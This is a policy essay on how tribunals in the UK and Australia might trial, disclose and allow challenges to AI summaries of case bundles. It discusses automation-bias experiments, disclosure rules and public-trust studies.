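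The trial should record how the judges prepare as well as whether they spot errors. The tribunal could ask them to list the issues, write questions for the appellant and give a provisional view. This would show whether an omission changed a judge's preparation, even if she never noticed anything was missing. Afterwards the tribunal should tell the judges which errors they missed, but publish only the combined results so that nobody can use the trial to rank individual judges.

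*Human review*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to check that their involvement is meaningful. It also advises organisations to log when reviewers override the system and what they considered. In live appeals a tribunal should use only the logs, not mystery shopping, because someone could lose their case if a judge missed a planted error.

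*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares doctors who receive some wrong AI recommendations with doctors who receive only correct ones. All had at least ten hours of training in using AI, according to Find Trial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*. Another experiment, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 AI-trained doctors to test a prompt meant to make them check more carefully. A tribunal could test its own safeguards similarly, for example by giving only half of the judges a reminder to look for omissions.

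The main weakness of planted errors is that they are too common. A judge who finds two in her first three files will read the rest suspiciously, so the trial will make her look more careful than she is in her normal work. The mammogram experiment addressed this by starting with ten correct suggestions. A tribunal could do the same, or spread the faulty summaries over several months of training exercises. It should at least report separately how many judges caught the first error they met.

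### A trial in which the judge goes first

Planted errors show how many mistakes judges miss, but not how often the tool's output leads a judge to abandon a correct view. To measure that, the tribunal has to know what the judge thought beforehand. She reads the bundle without AI, then writes down the issues and a provisional conclusion and submits them. She sees the tool's output only after that, and decides whether to change anything.

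*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of doctors who examine tissue samples, measures automation bias by counting how often someone changes a correct judgement because the AI is wrong. A tribunal can score its trial the same way. Suppose judges correctly identify all the main issues in 150 of 200 appeals. After seeing the tool's list, they add the missing issues in 20 of the other 50, but drop an important one in six of the 150. The tool has improved the total by 14 appeals, but the tribunal also knows that it misled judges in six.

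This works well for dates, documents and issues, where experienced readers can usually agree on the right answer, but less well for credibility. If the judge believes the appellant at first and then changes her mind, a second judge may not be able to tell which view was correct. The tribunal can still record the change and check whether AI output tends to move judges in one direction, such as towards refusal.

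Having judges read the bundle before the AI summary may also be a good safeguard in itself. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research in which people relied on AI less when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. But reading the bundle first saves little time, so a trial could randomly assign half of the judges to start from the bundle and half from the summary. Comparing the two groups would show how many more facts judges miss when they use the faster method of starting from the summary.

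A judge who has already made up her mind may use AI to confirm her view. Sargeant describes a study by Liu and Li of courts in Shenzhen, China, where judges decide first, a language model drafts the reasoning, and the judges revise it. The researchers warn of "echoes of bias", in which the tool supplies arguments for whatever the judge already thinks. A judge who works this way also loses the benefit of writing the reasons herself. Having the judge form a view before using the tool therefore makes more sense when it produces lists and summaries than when it drafts reasons.

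How the tribunal assigns the tool also affects what it can learn. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes several designs, including these four:

- **Parallel:** some judges always have the tool and others never do. This is simple but needs many judges, because they differ so much in speed and style.
- **Interleaved:** each judge has the tool for some cases, chosen at random. Judges serve as their own comparison, but habits they pick up with the tool may affect how they read without it.
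- **Stepped wedge:** groups get the tool at different times. A tribunal could let its hearing centres start in random order, which suits a rollout that will happen anyway.
- **One group, before and after:** people do the same task first without the tool and then with it. This flatters the tool, because by the second attempt they have already read the file.

### Differences between applicants

An average error rate can look acceptable even when one group of appellants bears a disproportionate share of the errors. Suppose a fifth of appellants gave evidence through an interpreter, and the tool makes an important mistake in 10% of their cases but only 2.5% of the others. The overall rate is 4%, but half of the mistakes are in cases where the appellant used an interpreter.

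Such differences are plausible. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that summarising interviews with people whose first language isn't English adds risks of inaccuracy and misinterpretation. The group campaigns against these tools, and its claim rests on argument rather than measurement. But Sargeant reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of social workers found transcription errors with some accents, and a record in which the software had invented references to suicidal thoughts.

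The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes between cases with and without summaries for the most common nationality, but acknowledged that its pilot was too small to test every characteristic. Under the 300-case rule, a tribunal needs about 300 error-free cases from Arabic speakers to show that the error rate for them is below 1%, and another 300 for each other group it wants to check. Using closed cases makes this feasible, because the tribunal can deliberately choose more files from small groups.

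The tribunal should compare interviews conducted with and without an interpreter, measuring both how often the tool makes errors and how often judges catch them. Interpreted interviews can be confusing to read even when the transcript is accurate, so a judge may be less likely to notice that a summary has distorted one. The same comparison would be useful for appellants with and without lawyers.

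### Skills that fade

A three-month trial can't show what happens to judges who use AI for years. Judges need to be able to read a difficult bundle to notice that a summary is wrong, and those who rarely practise this skill may get worse at it. A catch rate of 80% in the first year could then fall even if the tool doesn't change.

The evidence so far suggests that relying on AI may weaken people's skills. Medical Economics reports signs of lost skill among endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after they began using AI. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people who received fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. For judges, the only evidence is opinion. In a study of 12 UK judges that Sargeant describes, concern about losing core skills was strongest in the lower courts, where some feared the effect of relying on AI summaries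 and draft reasoning. Twelve volunteers can't represent the judiciary, and they were describing a worry about the future.

A tribunal could test whether using the tool weakens judges' skill at reading files. Judges would read a few closed files without AI before they get access to the tool, and again every year afterwards. A falling score would suggest that they were losing the skill, but the tribunal would need a comparison group to rule out other causes, such as heavier caseloads. It could create one by giving half of its newly appointed judges access a year later than the rest.

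Sitting judges in England and Wales already have Copilot Chat, so it is too late to measure how they worked before it. New judges may not provide a clean baseline either, since 61% of UK lawyers already used AI at work according to an August 2025 vendor survey, which Sargeant cites with some caution.

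## What parties should be told and how they can challenge AI use

A trial can show that a tribunal's judges miss four errors in ten, but not which later appeals will contain the errors they miss. The applicant is often best placed to notice an error in her own case, because she knows facts such as which fortnights she worked. To get it corrected, she has to know that the tribunal used AI, see what the tool produced, and have a way to challenge the error.

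Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal already has detailed rules about telling others when AI has been used, but they apply to parties.

### What a party must disclose

The Administrative Review Tribunal adapted its practice direction of 20 August 2026 from one the Federal Court issued in April. It covers everyone involved in a case apart from the tribunal, including lawyers, witnesses, interpreters and the department. Four terms set out what they may have to do:

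- **Verification** is checking AI-assisted material against the facts, evidence or law before relying on it.
- **Explanation** is being able to say which tool they used, how they used it, and who checked the output and how.
- **Disclosure** is telling the tribunal that they used generative AI.
- **Certification** is a written statement, from a named person, that they have done the other three.

Parties must always verify AI-assisted material and be ready to explain it, but they don't have to disclose every use. Disclosure is compulsory mainly for evidence, for example if AI translated a witness statement, analysed the information behind an expert's opinion or created an image. An AI summary at the top of a search page doesn't count unless the person materially relies on it. The tribunal can order disclosure or certification in any case.

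If the café worker uses Google Translate to translate her Vietnamese statement into English, she should say so near the top of the document. As far as she knows, she should name the tool and state whether someone competent in both languages checked the translation, whether anyone changed it afterwards and whether the original is available. The disclosure can be brief. The tribunal offers an optional checklist, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Administrative Review Tribunal adopts practice direction on generative AI use in proceedings* (2026).

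If an applicant breaks these rules, the tribunal may ask her to explain or correct the document. It may also give the document less weight if the breach makes it less reliable, or refuse to rely on it if nobody can show that it is accurate. When a lawyer breaks the rules, the tribunal may refer the lawyer to a regulator, but it will usually decide the case first so that the client doesn't suffer. An applicant without a lawyer doesn't have this protection, because she made the mistake in her own case.

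### What the tribunal tells her

The direction does not apply to the tribunal's internal administration. It also provides that the tribunal's failure to follow it does not affect the validity of anything the tribunal does. A party can still challenge a decision on other legal grounds, but she can't rely on the direction.

| | A party who uses AI | The tribunal, when its staff use AI |
|---|---|---|
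| Telling others | Must disclose it for most AI-assisted evidence, and whenever the tribunal asks | Publishes a general statement about its tools |
| Checking | Must check output against its sources | Internal policy requires users to check output |
| Explaining | Must be able to explain the tool, its use and the check | The direction gives parties no right to an explanation |
| If something goes wrong | Evidence may lose weight | The direction provides no remedy |

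Part of this difference is reasonable. The code bars members from entering case data into AI, so a member who obeys it has no AI summary to disclose. Parties also have an interest in the result, and some have cited cases that don't exist. But the code doesn't bind the associate who prepares a research note for the member or the registry officer who sorts the file. A tribunal confident that its staff don't use AI on a case would lose little by promising to tell the parties if they ever did.

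The gap matters more in the UK because immigration judges may use AI on the bundle itself. Judges don't generally have to describe their preparatory work, so an appellant may never learn that the judge started from a list of issues that Copilot produced.

### A notice that arrives in time

Without a notice, the café worker can easily misunderstand why she lost. If the decision records that she was paid A$800 for work in May, she may think the member disbelieved her when she said the work was in April. If she knew that AI had prepared the chronology, she could check whether the tool had confused the date of the payment with the date of the work.

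The tax judge in *VP Evans* volunteered a notice that named the tool and the task, which made it more useful than a general warning that the tribunal may use AI. But it came at the end of the decision, too late for the parties to correct a summary before he relied on it.

Existing rules on telling parties about AI use don't fit tribunal pilots well. The right to information in UK data protection law doesn't apply when a judge uses an AI summary, because a person still makes the decision. The US memorandum on government AI only encourages notice in pilots.

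A notice takes almost no work to write, but the tribunal would have more work answering complaints from people who lose and blame the AI, even when the tool made no error. If the tribunal put the same sentence on every letter to cover spellcheckers and email, people would soon stop reading it. The direction's threshold for parties would help here, because it excuses incidental output that nobody materially relies on.

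### Seeing the summary and correcting it

An appellant who receives a notice knows to look for mistakes, but he can't find an omission in a document he hasn't seen. For example, an asylum appellant's interview might mention, on page 212 of the bundle, that the police came for his brother, and the AI list of issues might leave this out. If the tribunal sent him the list a week before the hearing, he might point out the omission. The judge could then ask about his brother, which would cost far less than a second appeal.

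When a party uses AI to make a chronology, the other side can already read it and object. Tribunals don't appear to share the chronologies they make themselves. They could rightly argue that some uses of AI are part of a judge's confidential preparation. If a judge asks Copilot whether her draft is convincing, disclosing the exchange would reveal what she thinks of the case. Disclosing an index or chronology that a tool made from the parties' own documents, before the judge had formed a view, would reveal very little. A list of issues is closer to the judge's thinking, but judges often tell the parties what they see as the issues.

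Corrections would use up some of the time the tool saves. If judges spent 20 minutes on corrections for each of the 104,400 asylum appeals in the backlog, that would take 34,800 hours, or a year's work for about 23 judges. If AI saved an hour per appeal, corrections would use up a third of the saving. The tribunal would also have to translate summaries for many appellants and explain that the judge hasn't adopted them.

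People with lawyers would probably benefit most. Sargeant describes a study by Blackham of 1,208 age discrimination cases in UK employment tribunals. Claimants with legal representation won 46.5% of the time, compared with 34.7% for all claimants. Lawyers may pick stronger cases, so this doesn't measure how much they help. But an appellant without a lawyer may not realise that the visit to his brother matters, and will read the list of issues as the official version of his case. The tribunal should ask him a plain question, such as "Is there anything important that this leaves out?", and the judge should still read the bundle.

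### Keeping a record

Suppose the tribunal discovers in June that its summariser has been leaving out handwritten medical notes since an update in March. It can contact the people affected only if it knows which cases used that version. A useful record would include the documents the tool received, the instructions, the output, the model version and any corrections the judge made. If the output isn't kept, an applicant would have to prove what a deleted summary said.

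The UK's data protection regulator and Canada's draft amendments already support recording when people override a system. The Australian practice direction relies on parties being able to reconstruct how they used a tool, which is hard months later without notes.

A log of this kind would cost little to store, but it would hold additional copies of psychiatric reports and accounts of persecution, all of which would need protection. The tribunal could give parties the summaries and chronologies on request but keep a judge's questions about her own draft sealed unless a court orders their release.

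### Reasons that point to the evidence

A judge who writes "the appellant's account changed over time" may have taken that from a summary. If she writes that he gave March as the date of his arrest on page 40 and May on page 118, anyone can check both pages. The judge has to check them too, and may find that page 118 gives the date of his release. Page references are therefore a good way to expose facts that a tool has invented or distorted.

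Page references don't help with omissions, because the judge can't cite a page she doesn't know about. Current AI tools can also add references themselves, so a correct page number doesn't show that the judge read the page.

This adds perhaps half an hour to each decision, and the idea is widely accepted in principle. Under the Australian direction, parties who use AI should make sure that their references to evidence are accurate and that others can trace country information to a real source. Sargeant also describes interviews by Dhungel and Heine with 20 German judges, who thought that the duty to give reasons, and the parties' right to challenge those reasons, set constitutional limits on opaque AI tools.

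However, parties need the reasons in writing. Many of the decisions in Blackham's sample had no full written reasons online, because employment tribunals often give reasons orally and the parties don't always ask for a written version. A tribunal that used AI to summarise the evidence in a case could provide written reasons automatically.

### A second look by a person

Some errors will come to light only after the decision. Reconsideration means that a person, ideally someone other than the first judge, looks at the case again and can change the result. That person should work from the original documents rather than the same AI summary.

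The café worker can already ask the Australian tribunal for a second review, but most applicants in visa and other cases can't. In the UK, the data protection right to have a human intervene wouldn't help either, because a tribunal judge who read a summary and signed the decision would almost certainly count as meaningfully involved. In the ARIHQ case, the Quebec court ordered a fresh decision by a new arbitrator, but the claimants had to go to court to get it.

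A general right to reconsideration would be expensive, since nearly everyone who loses has a reason to try again. The department could use it too, leaving a refugee who had won his appeal unsure whether the result would stand. A narrower right would be more practical. The party would have a short deadline to identify a document that the AI output omitted or misrepresented and explain how the error might have changed the result. This right would depend on the earlier safeguards, because a party can't meet the test without knowing that the tribunal used AI and seeing the output.

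### Two experiments on UK benefit appeals

All these safeguards rest on the assumption that it is good for people to know about the AI, but two experiments suggest that knowing may reduce their trust in the tribunal. Joe Tomlinson and colleagues published the experiments in 2025 as *The Hidden Cost of Quick Wins*. Sargeant calls them the largest experiments on UK public attitudes to AI in administrative tribunals.

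Participants, chosen to match the UK population, read a description of a benefits appeal in the First-tier Tribunal. They were randomly assigned a version with or without AI. In the first experiment (1,186 participants), the AI summarised the bundle. In the second (1,242 participants), it recorded and summarised the hearing. The table shows how many participants agreed with two statements about the process.

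| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle summary: the process was fair | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Bundle summary: the judge could make an informed decision (strongly agreed) | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| Hearing summary: the process was fair | 23.3% | 14.5% |
| Hearing summary: the judge could make an informed decision | 30.4% | 19.0% |

The AI groups also gave lower ratings for dignity, privacy and transparency, and all the differences were statistically significant. In their comments, participants often called AI a shortcut that didn't suit a judge's role. Some feared that the government could use it to manipulate the result.

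With about 600 people in each group, the fall of 36 percentage points in the first experiment is far too large to be chance. The estimate of nearly 9 points in the second is less precise, and the fall could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 13 points. It is safer to compare people only within each experiment than to conclude that they mind a bundle summary much more than a hearing summary, because the groups without AI also gave very different answers (57.9% and 23.3%). Sargeant doesn't explain this difference, and the two descriptions may have differed in other ways.

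### What an imagined appeal can show

Participants were randomly assigned to read about AI or not, so the AI version of the description must have caused the lower ratings. This is an advantage over surveys that only ask people whether they like AI.

The experiments can't show how actual appellants would react. Someone who imagines a benefit appeal for five minutes hasn't waited months for it or lost any money, and doesn't find out whether they won. Sir Geoffrey Vos has suggested, according to Eastern Eye, that people might come to prefer machines that deliver justice faster and more cheaply than human judges. Appellants who had waited two years might agree with him, or they might be even angrier that the judge had used AI to save time.

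The experiments also compared AI with the usual process rather than with help from a person. If a third group had read that a junior clerk summarised the bundle, they might have objected too, because they wanted the judge to read the bundle itself. Their objection would then be to the summary more than to the AI.

Most members of the public never appeal against a benefit decision. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which reports on what benefit recipients think of AI in welfare decisions, warns governments against designing such systems around majority opinion or aggregated data, because vulnerable groups bear the consequences of mistakes.

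### Kenya: a computer program or a human researcher

*The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* (Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,246 Kenyans and found no loss of legitimacy when a court used legal research from a computer program instead of a person. Participants read short cases about rule-breaking. In one, Martin rides a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall, where these taxis are forbidden, to stop a violent attack. A court then decides whether he broke the rule, guided by legal research from either "a legal researcher" or "a special computer program".

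Participants rated the legitimacy of the decision on a five-point scale, with an average of 3.51 when the human researcher helped and 3.49 when the program did. The data were about 25 times as likely if the type of help made no difference as if it did, which is stronger evidence than simply failing to find a difference. What the court decided mattered more, as decisions that followed the purpose of a rule scored 3.59 and those that followed its wording scored 3.40.

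The Kenyan and UK results don't really conflict. The Kenyan court used the program for legal research and nobody disputed what Martin had done, while the UK tool summarised the evidence, which most benefit appeals depend on. "A special computer program" also sounds more like a legal database than a chatbot. Kenya has a backlog of about 500,000 cases, so people there may be more open to anything that speeds up the courts.

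### The United States: a small loss or a large one

Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, asked 1,800 Americans about a judge who set bail or passed sentence using expertise alone, an AI tool alone, or both.

| | Expertise alone | Expertise and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
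| Procedural justice (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Words chosen to describe the judge (positive minus negative) | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

Adding AI to the judge's expertise lowered legitimacy ratings by only 0.08 points, about a fifth of the typical spread between participants. But the scale may understate the effect, because only one of its seven questions was about the judge in the story. The other six were about judges in general, and reading one short case gave participants no reason to rate them differently. When participants chose words to describe the judge they had read about, relying on AI alone did far more damage.

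The Nuffield Foundation (2026) notes in a policy brief that groups who distrust the present system may see AI as a chance to make it fairer. The American study supports this only weakly. Black participants gave judges higher legitimacy scores than white or Hispanic participants did, but this was an average across all three versions, including the one without AI. The effect of AI on legitimacy did not differ significantly by race. A German experiment that Sargeant describes provides somewhat better evidence. Members of the public became more willing to accept AI in sentencing after they learned how unequal human sentences are, but judges' views did not change.

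### When someone explains the AI

A study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, announced in November 2026, suggests that how a court tells people about AI matters a great deal. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 UK adults imagined losing a case that a court had decided with help from AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

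On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60, still below the midpoint of 4. People who got an explanation also reported less intention to appeal, averaging 4.46 or 4.33 depending on the type of explanation, compared with 5.26 without one. The researchers think explanations work mainly by making people feel that the court respects them.

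Everyone in this study knew that the court had used AI, so the study can't show whether telling people about it is better than not telling them. Even the group that trusted the court most might have trusted it more if it had not used AI.

The drop in appeals is also a mixed result. It is good if people give up appeals they would have lost. But a clear account of how a summariser works would reassure the asylum appellant just as much if the summary had left out his brother, and he would then be less likely to challenge a wrong decision. Accountability requires explanations that help people find mistakes as well as make them feel respected.

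Human checking can also preserve trust, at least for some tasks. Meers, Leishman and colleagues surveyed 1,127 carers in England about AI note-taking at social care assessments. According to Sargeant's summary, people trusted AI notes about as much as handwritten ones if a person reviewed them, and less if nobody did. In the tribunal experiments, ratings fell sharply even though a judge still made the decision. This may be because a social worker who reviews the notes was at the meeting and can remember what people said, while a judge who reads a summary of a bundle may never have read the bundle.

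### Telling people something that may lower their trust

Disclosing AI use poses a dilemma for tribunals, because some people will trust them less for it, even where the AI did its job well. Just labelling a document as AI-written can have this effect. In a Czech experiment described by Sargeant, 75 lawyers and law students scored legal documents that people had written. They gave an average of 4.69 out of 5 for correctness when the documents were labelled as human-written and 4.21 when they were labelled as AI-written.

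Tribunals that don't disclose their use of AI avoid this loss of trust, but an applicant can't challenge an AI summary she doesn't know about. The trust they keep is also fragile, because a freedom of information request or a leaked training video can reveal the AI use, and people would then wonder what else the tribunal had kept from them.

People's trust in a tool is also a poor guide to its reliability. In a small American study by Hagan, which Sargeant also reports, 15 people tried an AI tool for legal help. Their average trust rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, although the tool had invented cases and referred people to services in the wrong place. Members of the public who doubted AI summaries in tribunals had better grounds for their view. They worried that the judge would be less well informed, and no published UK evaluation has shown that judges catch what a summary leaves out.

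The case for disclosure therefore seems stronger, provided that people can act on the information. Telling an applicant only that AI is being used risks the loss of trust that Tomlinson and his colleagues measured, with little benefit to her. If the tribunal also gives her the summary and invites her to correct it, she can protect herself and perhaps receive some of the respect that mattered in the Dublin study.

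Nobody has yet tested that combination on tribunal users, but a test would be fairly easy. Researchers could give volunteers a short benefit file and an AI summary that leaves out one important payslip. Some would get no notice, some only a notice, and some a notice with the summary and a form for corrections. Another group would be told that a clerk had written the summary. The researchers could ask whether the process felt fair and count how many people noticed that the payslip was missing.

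In the meantime, the Australian tribunal could apply its own direction to itself. It could fill in its model disclosure for an AI-made chronology with the tool it used and the name of the person who checked the chronology. It could then send the disclosure to the café worker before her hearing, in Vietnamese if she needs it, with the chronology attached.
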